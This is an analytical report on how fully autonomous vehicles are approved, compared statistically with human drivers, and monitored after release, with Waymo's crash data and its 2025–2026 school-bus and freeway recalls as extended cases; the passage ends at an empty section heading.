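The new UN rules are the nearest thing to a world standard, but they aren't yet in force. The UN's vehicle regulation forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

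The forum prepared two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. The regulation is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale. A parallel technical regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both texts require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system, as UN News (2026) reports, and monitor its cars after release.

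The rules set few thresholds that a system must meet. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests. The draft technical regulation requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it also means that two authorities could reach different decisions on the same safety case.

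The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, already sets binding EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Authorities assess whether the manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant scenarios and whether its test results, including simulations, are credible. The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, which at 25 mph is one per 250 million miles. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Commenting on a draft, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed the requirement that cars anticipate danger but complained that the rules did not explicitly assess whether they do. Reference driver models also fail to assess anticipation when they start at the robotaxi's own speed.

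In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission had consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low. According to a UK government policy paper, the Commissions also proposed that a company should put each vehicle forward for authorisation and that the authority should check the company's reputation and finances. The Act adopted this proposal and makes the company responsible for how the vehicle drives. In 2025 ministers said they aimed to have the full system working in the second half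 of 2027.

In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that the national regulation China is writing builds on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Chinese ministries launched a pilot programme in November 2023 to approve individual models with Level 3 or Level 4 systems.

The United States has no comparable federal approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags, and Sidley found in March 2026 that the country still had no extensive federal regulation of automated driving. The regulator, NHTSA, asked for ideas in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). In December 2024 it proposed a voluntary programme, which Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Sweeping Voluntary Program for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes. In January 2026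 NHTSA sought comments on the UN text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), but each country decides whether to adopt that text. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would give NHTSA clearer authority and replace the differing state rules. For now, NHTSA's main power is to act on defects in cars already on the road.

California fills part of the gap with permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles approves where and in what conditions a company may run driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission regulates paid rides. When Waymo expanded its service, it sent the commission the department's 21 November 2025 approval of its new operational design domain. For an earlier expansion, Waymo also revised its passenger safety plan. The state can withdraw a permit, as it did with Cruise.

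### Who checks the argument

The company that writes a safety case wants to release the car, so an independent review is valuable. UL 4600 requires an assessor who is independent of the developers, but the standard is voluntary in the United States. In the EU, an approval authority checks the safety case, as it will under the UN regulation. The authority can require more tests, but it depends on the company for most of the data. It also needs staff who can find the weak step in an argument like the one about driveways. If they confirmed only that all four rates had supporting evidence, they would miss the twentyfold error.

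After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) asked for outside review before companies test on public roads. It recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety self-assessments, and that NHTSA evaluate whether their plans included adequate safeguards, such as monitoring the test operator. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, and the programme NHTSA proposed five years later was still voluntary.

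## Comparing deployed vehicles with human drivers

Once a fleet is carrying passengers, researchers can use its crash record to test the safety case without a simulator. A comparison with human drivers must account for mileage as well as crashes, because raw counts are misleading. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crashes per mile fell.

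Waymo publishes the largest record that includes both. The newest release, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), runs through June 2026 and covers 271.3 million rider-only miles, which are miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. The cars drove in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

### The counts behind the percentages

Waymo reports 0.01 crashes per million miles in which someone was seriously injured or killed, against a human benchmark of 0.21. That is 95% fewer, or 55 fewer crashes. The rounded rate of 0.01 could mean two, three or four crashes, but the other published figures settle it. If Waymo had w crashes and human drivers would have had B over the same distance, then

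B − w = 55 and w/B = 0.052,

so B is 58 and w is 3. The city figures agree, with one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. The same calculation works for the other outcomes:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
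| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals allow for luck in Waymo's counts. For three crashes, the upper end is the expected number x at which a fleet would have only a 2.5% chance of having three or fewer:

e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6) = 0.025,

which gives 8.8. The lower end is the expected number at which three or more would be equally unlikely, and that is 0.6. Dividing both by 58 gives the range in the table. These intervals treat the human figure as exact. Waymo's own method allows for chance there too, but with billions of human miles it makes almost no difference.

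Three crashes are enough to show a large reduction, but not to measure it precisely. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the figures through March 2026, which also work out to three crashes. Waymo therefore drove about another 50 million miles without a fourth. At its earlier rate, the chance of that was roughly 50%, so it isn't evidence of improvement.

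The count in the top row also depends on police reports, because Waymo includes a crash only if a report confirms its severity and marks the severity "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates, and cover passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo then weights these figures by where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on quiet streets and five downtown, and do 80% of their driving on quiet streets. Their average is 1.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 4.2, because comparing it with 1.8 would make it look more than twice as dangerous as it is. (These numbers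 are illustrative, as are those introduced with "suppose" or "if" below.) Waymo's adjusted benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the number of reported human injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the estimate for human drivers would fall from 1,024 injury crashes to about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly too favourable to human drivers.

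The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a fleet's record includes every crash that one of its vehicles is in. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so a benchmark of human crashes per mile would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high by comparison.

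Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the record includes crashes in which another car ran into a robotaxi stopped at a red light. It would also include a crash in which a motorcyclist hit a robotaxi that braked needlessly. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a robotaxi stopped abruptly and the two cars behind it collided only with each other, neither the count nor the percentage would change. Police data on human drivers use the same criteria, so the comparison is consistent, but it can miss harm that an unusual driving style causes to others.

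The crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires. A change to the reporting rule took effect after 16 June 2025, partway through the data series (Waymo, 2025). Operators must still report every alleged injury and every airbag deployment, so the change mainly affects the reporting of minor collisions. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions between vehicles or with fixed objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

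The fullest account of the method is a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, which Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections. An earlier paper had found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the overall result has changed little as the mileage has grown almost fortyfold. Peer reviewers have checked the method but not the results from miles added since the 2025 study, which make up nearly four-fifths of the current release.

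### What the crash types suggest about prediction

The reduction varies widely between types of injury crash:

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 12 | 68 | 82% |
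| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Following on from an earlier collision | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The intersection figure is the most encouraging for prediction. Most of these crashes begin with one driver's mistake, such as running a red light or misjudging a gap. Because the benchmark counts both vehicles, the average driver makes the mistake in only about half of them. A car that never made such mistakes, but couldn't avoid other drivers' mistakes, would still have had about 200 of the 404 crashes. Waymo had 15, so it must have avoided most of the crashes that other drivers' mistakes would have caused.

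Good forecasts could help explain the lower crash rates, but so could fast reactions, lower speeds and routes with fewer difficult turns. Crash counts can't show how much each contributes. The single-vehicle figure has little to do with predicting other people, since it mostly reflects the absence of drowsy or drunk driving and the computer's ability to keep the vehicle on the road.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal crash reports on automated cars from all operators with a national sample of crashes of human-driven cars, using a language model to sort the written accounts. In crashes between two vehicles crossing at right angles, the automated car was stationary at impact 20% of the time, compared with 0.4% for human-driven cars in the same position. An automated car might be stationary because it braked early for someone who failed to yield, or because it stopped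 in the wrong place, as Cruise's did during its left turn.

### Who ran into whom

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. The Waymo was in front in most of its front-to-rear crashes, so the reduction of only 48% in this type of crash doesn't necessarily mean that the cars are poor at predicting when traffic ahead will slow.

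Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's rate of rear-ending other vehicles was 91% lower than that of human drivers, while its rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower. Human drivers as a group are in each role equally often, so these reductions mean that Waymo's cars rear-end another vehicle about 9 times for every 60 times they are rear-ended, a ratio of 0.15. Jang found a similar ratio of 0.12 across all operators in crashes above a severity threshold. Both analyses use the same federal reports, so they don't independently confirm each other.

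If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88 injury crashes, a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead in 9 or 10 of them and was hit from behind in the rest. Human drivers would have had about 84 crashes of each kind. By this rough estimate, nearly all of the improvement comes from Waymos hitting the vehicle ahead less often, and they are rear-ended in injury crashes almost as often as human drivers are. The estimate is less favourable than Teoh's 40%, partly because it covers only injuries and uses a ratio from earlier years.

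At least one vehicle's airbag inflated in 80 of Waymo's crashes, but the Waymo's own inflated in only about 13. Front airbags usually inflate because of a frontal impact, so this too is what one would expect if other vehicles were mostly running into the Waymos.

It remains unclear whether the robotaxis' braking contributes to these crashes. Jang points out that automated cars are stationary in 52% of the cases where someone rear-ends them, compared with 65% for human drivers, and finds no sign in this that abrupt braking is to blame. This check is weak because a car that brakes hard may be hit while it is still slowing down. Settling the question would require records of how hard each car was braking and why.

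The operators' written accounts also don't reliably show which vehicle struck the other. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of them from the operators' accounts. Jang therefore based the ratio on the damage records.

### Outside checks

Waymo designed the comparison and supplied the mileage. It also publishes a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, so outsiders can check which ones it counted. Critics still want more independent evaluations, according to Quartz's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report.

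The best comparison so far is Teoh's study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers read the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 that human drivers would have had. The researchers had to judge which crashes were reportable, but Waymo's advantage would disappear only if they had missed two out of every three of its reportable crashes.

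IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's current 82%. The results for San Francisco differ much more. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo now reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different years and severities, and Waymo's benchmark gives extra weight to the dangerous parts of the city where its cars drive most. Robotaxis may also avoid serious crashes in San Francisco better than minor ones. The gap is a good reason to publish results with and without the weighting.

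IIHS still depended on Waymo for mileage data and on operators for the crash descriptions. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Who the human drivers are

The benchmark describes the average driver, not a careful one. Waymo argues that this is the right way to measure its effect on current roads.

A rough calculation suggests that a Waymo is probably safer than a careful driver too. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 10% of the miles but have half the crashes. The remaining drivers would then have 0.12 serious crashes per million miles instead of 0.21, and 2.1 injury crashes instead of 3.8. Waymo would still have about 91% fewer serious crashes and 68% fewer injury crashes than those drivers.

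Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a human-driven car always contains somebody who could be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Jang found that among driverless crashes above the severity threshold, someone was injured in 44% of those with a passenger and 14% of those without. The overall rate was 28%, compared with 66% for similar human crashes, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap.

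If every Waymo had carried a passenger and injuries had risen in proportion, the 183 injury crashes would have become about 285, and the reduction would have been 72%. This estimate is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different hours. Waymo's main reply is that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in crashes with airbag deployments is also 82%. This is persuasive evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

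Waymo excludes freeways from the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and the comparison includes little driving in snow because none of Waymo's current cities gets much. The benchmark also uses yearly traffic averages, so it can't adjust for the time of day, although Waymo's research finds crash rates are higher late at night. Excluding freeways matters most for assessing prediction, because prediction errors are more dangerous at high speed.

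Safer cars could in principle cause more crashes by adding traffic. Waymo puts the break-even point at an 80% increase in total driving, but this is too low. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, robotaxis would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. However, any crashes on trips that replace a train journey or an evening at home are additional, because those trips replace no human driving.

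### Insurance claims

Insurance data avoid some of these problems, because people file claims for many crashes that are never reported to the police. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers. These were third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from the other side, so they reflect responsibility more closely than the crash counts do.

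The first study, published in 2024, covered 3.8 million miles. Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. The second study covered 25 million miles, over which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. It also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car on the road. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

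Comparing Waymo with newer human-driven cars helps to answer Koopman and Widen's concern that a self-driving car may look safe because of its other equipment. For every 100 injury claims involving the average car, Waymo has 8 over the same distance, and a newer car with a human driver has about 80. The newer equipment therefore reduces claims by roughly a fifth, and most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the driving. But Swiss Re did the research with Waymo, and a claim can take a long time to arrive and depends on somebody choosing to make it.

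### Why deaths are too rare to compare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because its vehicles have driven too few miles for a meaningful result. It counted three crashes in its serious-injury category, which includes deaths, so at most three were fatal.

At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's distance. This estimate is rough, since the average includes freeways and rural roads and the right figure for Waymo's streets is different. If a fleet had one death when three were expected, its true rate could be anywhere from 99% lower than the human rate to almost 90% higher. Even if the fleet had no deaths, the rule of three would only just show that its rate was below the human rate.

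Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week in June, according to Alvarez. At that pace, it would need about four more years to reach the 1.1 billion miles required to show a death rate half that of human drivers. A growing fleet will get there sooner, but it will be running newer software than Waymo used for most of the miles recorded so far.

People have died in crashes that involved Waymos. Late on 7 August 2026, a car hit a man on Maple Avenue in Dallas and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash began much as the Cruise dragging did. Whether the Waymo could have avoided him depends on how fast it was moving and how long before the impact he entered its lane.

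The current data don't include the Dallas death because they stop in June and don't cover that city. If it had happened in a city the data cover, Waymo's method would count it in full, even though another driver hit the man first. Because the expected total is about three deaths, one such case can change the estimated rate by a third.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

IIHS found 10 police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles between 2021 and 2024, and 50 involving Cruise. These counts can't be converted into crash rates because only Waymo had published its driverless mileage. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about four such crashes per million miles, so ten crashes would be about 2.5 times the human rate over 1 million miles, but about a quarter of it over 10 million.

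Jang's method does not require mileage data because it compares kinds of crashes. Even with the largest operator excluded, automated cars struck the vehicle ahead far less often than they were struck, with a ratio of 0.14 (interval 0 to 0.45). The data stop in 2024, and until then the only large driverless fleet apart from Waymo's had been Cruise's. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about Zoox's current robotaxis or Tesla's Cybercab.

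A crash rate for Tesla's supervised cars would measure the software and the human supervisor together. A low rate could mean that the software drives well or that supervisors often intervene to prevent crashes. Assessing the driverless cars would require Tesla to publish their miles separately, along with their crashes sorted by severity and city.

The US reporting rule doesn't cover driving in China, so these studies leave out Chinese robotaxi fleets such as Baidu's. A fair comparison would need Chinese crash and mileage data for human drivers on the same streets, since traffic and police reporting there differ from Phoenix's. Waymo's record can't be used to judge these fleets, because crash rates can differ between companies even in the same city. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile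 than Waymo's in San Francisco.

### Why a low crash rate doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate

Suppose a car predicts twice per mile whether someone will give way, and one in every 1,000 predictions is badly wrong. It then makes 2,000 bad predictions per million miles. If one in 3,000 of those leads to an injury crash, the car has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the same rate as Waymo. A car with twice as many bad predictions would also have that rate if its safeguards were good enough that only one in 6,000 led to an injury crash.

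A company that used the two cars' identical crash records to justify moving them from city streets to 65 mph freeways could get very different results from each. The second car depends more on braking late and on other people getting out of the way, and both become harder as speed rises.

The record also pools every software version, which can hide a bad release. If one had driven 8 million miles at five times the usual injury rate, it would have added about 22 injury crashes, and Waymo's overall reduction would still have been 80%. Pooling also hides improvements. In explaining its statistics, Waymo mentions 34 crashes with airbag deployments over an earlier 71.1 million miles. That leaves about 46 for the next 200 million, so the rate fell by roughly half. The difference is too large to be luck, although new cities and routes may explain some of it.

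Only the fleet's logs can show how good the forecasts are, because they include the harmless errors that crash rates omit. Crash rates also omit dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone, such as passing a stopped school bus.

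## Monitoring and correcting the system after release

A company whose cars drive past stopped school buses has to notice the behaviour before it kills a child, find out why it happens, change the software and check that the change worked.

### From an event to a checked fix

The cycle starts with an event, such as a crash, a complaint, a police citation or an odd manoeuvre in the logs. Engineers judge how badly it could have ended, which may be much worse than how it did end. If the event could have been serious, the company restricts where or when the cars drive while it looks for the cause. It then writes a fix, retests the software and releases it. Finally, it checks on the road that the behaviour has stopped. Companies can easily neglect this check, because by then the problem looks solved.

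Every car runs the same software, so a delay at any step in correcting a fault keeps the whole fleet driving with it for longer. If the correction takes eight weeks, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week covers 16 million miles with the fault.

Retesting has to cover more than the behaviour that went wrong, because an update can also break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. They look for regressions by replaying a library of earlier scenarios on each new version, but the library contains only the situations that people chose to save.

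A staged release can catch some of the rest. Suppose a company first updates a tenth of its cars, and the fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses in the next fortnight. The old software wrongly passes one bus in 1,000 and the new software passes one in 100. The updated cars meet 500 buses and pass about five. If the update had changed nothing, they would have passed 0.5 on average, and the chance of five or more would be about one in 6,000. The engineers therefore have strong evidence of a regression after five violations. If they had updated every car at once, there would have been about 50. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those introduced with "suppose" or "if" below.)

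### What the crash-reporting rules miss

US operators have to report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order of 2021. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo told the agency about the collision the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA. The order works well for a case like that, but it doesn't cover near misses or traffic violations without a collision.

NHTSA learned from the media that a Waymo in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus in September 2025 and then driven around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed the bus's extended crossing arm near students who were getting off, then drove along the other side of the bus past its stop arm. The agency opened an investigation in October.

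All 519 of the Austin school district's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A district without cameras would probably have recorded far fewer violations, so a low count elsewhere is weak evidence that Waymo's cars illegally passed fewer buses there.

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That number is needed to turn a count of violations into a rate. The agency also asked for video of each incident, including those that Waymo didn't have to report under the standing order.

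California has since expanded its own rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes broader data reporting and new standards for the staff who assist driverless cars remotely.

### Why the cars drove past school buses

Waymo's software tries not to block what the company calls priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, reports that after this release, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature had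 caused no known problem of this kind before the release.

A more accurate predictor could make a car more likely to pass a stopped school bus. Suppose the software moves the car aside when it estimates a probability above 50% that a bus is waiting for it, and an update raises the estimate for most stopped buses from 40% to 60%. The new estimate may be more accurate for city buses, which usually are waiting to pull away, and the average prediction error may fall. But the same change sends the car past a school bus with children crossing in front of it. Waymo hasn't published whether its new predictions were better overall, though it probably wouldn't have released them if it thought they were worse.

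| Date | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | Detection | A Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then went past; this was later identified as the first known event |
| October | Finding the cause | Engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced it to the changed predictions |
| 30 October | Judging severity | A safety committee ordered an urgent fix and began to assess the risk |
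| 5 to 17 November | Retesting and release | After validation, the fix reached all affected cars in stages |
| 2 December | Judging severity again | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall |
| 10 December | Reporting | Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 systems |

Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring, without a citation or a complaint, but took 38 days to decide on a fix and 56 days to get it into every car. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, from 25 September to 14 November. None of the events involved a collision.

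Waymo left out one step of the cycle, which was to restrict driving. On 20 November the Austin district demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether Waymo had stopped or planned to stop driving at those times. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025).

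Before deciding on the recall, the Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News, which implies about 3,500 in half a school year. By mid-January, the district had attributed 24 to Waymo, about 0.7% of that half-year figure. But to be no worse than the average driver, Waymo's cars would have had to make up about one in 145 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Outsiders can't tell whether they did without knowing the number of encounters.

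### A remote assistant answers "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The bus was loading students on the opposite side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop and that three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

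The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed, bringing the number of vehicles that had passed the bus to six.

In this case, the car had stopped correctly and then moved because a person gave it the wrong answer, so the prediction fault in the recall doesn't explain what happened. Less than six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistance played around school buses and what criteria it used to let a car proceed.

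A human check can make a car less safe if the software gives the answer too much weight. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at 95%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability is

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%.

That is far too high to drive past children when waiting would take perhaps half a minute. A second "No" from another agent would lower it to 0.2%, but only if the two agents made mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both used the same camera image.

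The NTSB hasn't yet explained the agent's answer. Four other cars had just driven past the bus, which might have suggested that its signals were off. The question may also have been confusing, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. A safer design would keep the car stopped, whatever the agent said, until its own sensors detected that the arms had folded or staff confirmed that they were stuck.

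### Did the fix work?

Austin's lawyer cited five violations after 5 November, the date of a letter in which Waymo told the district that its updates were in place. Some of the five may have involved the old software, because the update didn't reach the last cars until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence against the fix. The district's total rose from 19 in its November letter to 24 by mid-January, and unless the district was still working through old footage, those five additional violations happened after every affected car had the update.

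In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour test. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed. This isn't surprising, because even if the cars had made 100 approaches without a mistake, by the rule of three the failure rate could still have been as high as 3%.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether a recall remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. In one of the incidents that Austin documented, a driverless car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

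The rate of incidents may well have fallen after the software fix, even though most of those NHTSA counted came later, because the later period was much longer. Suppose 60 of 100 incidents came after the fix. If the cars met five times as many stopped buses in the later period, the rate fell by 70%, but if they met only one and a half times as many, it didn't change. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't do the calculation. In either case, the cars went on passing stopped buses, so the November update didn't solve the problem.

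The violations most likely had several causes, and the update removed one of them. The recall describes cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon. Hafezizadeh said that some cars hadn't stopped at all, and the car on East Oltorf Street moved on the advice of a remote agent. Suppose the prediction fault caused 60% of the violations. Removing it would leave 40%, and if the fleet then doubled, the count would rise to 80% of what it was before.

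Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. This could be true even if NHTSA is right, because the incidents after the fix may have happened mostly between November and March. In Austin, where every bus has a camera, several months of school without a citation would be good evidence that some later change worked. It would be much weaker evidence in cities where a violation is recorded only if someone happens to film the car. As of early December 2026, the query was still open and NHTSA had not found that the remedy failed. The agency could still press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

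### Floods, roadworks and smoke

In several of the 2026 recalls, the hazard was a condition of the road and not another road user.

| Hazard | What the cars did | First response | Software remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (Waymo, May) | Slowed for deep water but didn't stop | Limits by weather and place, the same day | Still in development at filing |
| Freeway roadworks (Waymo, June) | Drove past closure signs or between cones | Restrictions on freeway driving | Released from 16 June |
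| Heavy smoke (Zoox, July) | Could drive into smoke without detecting it | None described | Released |
| Closed freeway lanes (Waymo, November) | Entered closed lanes | No freeway driving | In development |
| Police hand signals (Waymo, November) | Failed to stay stopped | None described | Reportedly released |

Better forecasts of other people's movements would have done little to prevent most of these problems. In the flood case, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit that detected water it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. Waymo restricted driving the same day wherever the weather and the map suggested a similar risk. Zoox's fault was in detecting heavy smoke. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), the company's 105 systems might enter areas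 of low visibility, particularly at active emergency scenes.

The roadworks fault is more like the school-bus fault. On one day in April, five Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, as another had eight days earlier. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars avoid closures. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or put avoiding other freeway hazards first. In the second case, the software ranked sensible goals in the wrong order, as it did when it put clearing the way for a school bus ahead of staying stopped.

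This time Waymo kept its driverless cars off freeways until it had a software fix. It began installing the fix on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. Nine days is too short to confirm such a fix on the road. The failures described in the recall happened on three days in a little over five weeks, so even with the old software, there would be about an even chance of a nine-day period without a failure.

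On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The department called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department noted that the incursions had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps Waymo took after May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

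Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, covering 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One is for a fault that had led cars to enter closed freeway lanes 11 times and had no final fix when Hale (2026) described it in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from this fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The other recall is for cars that didn't stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand.

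### When to restrict and when to patch

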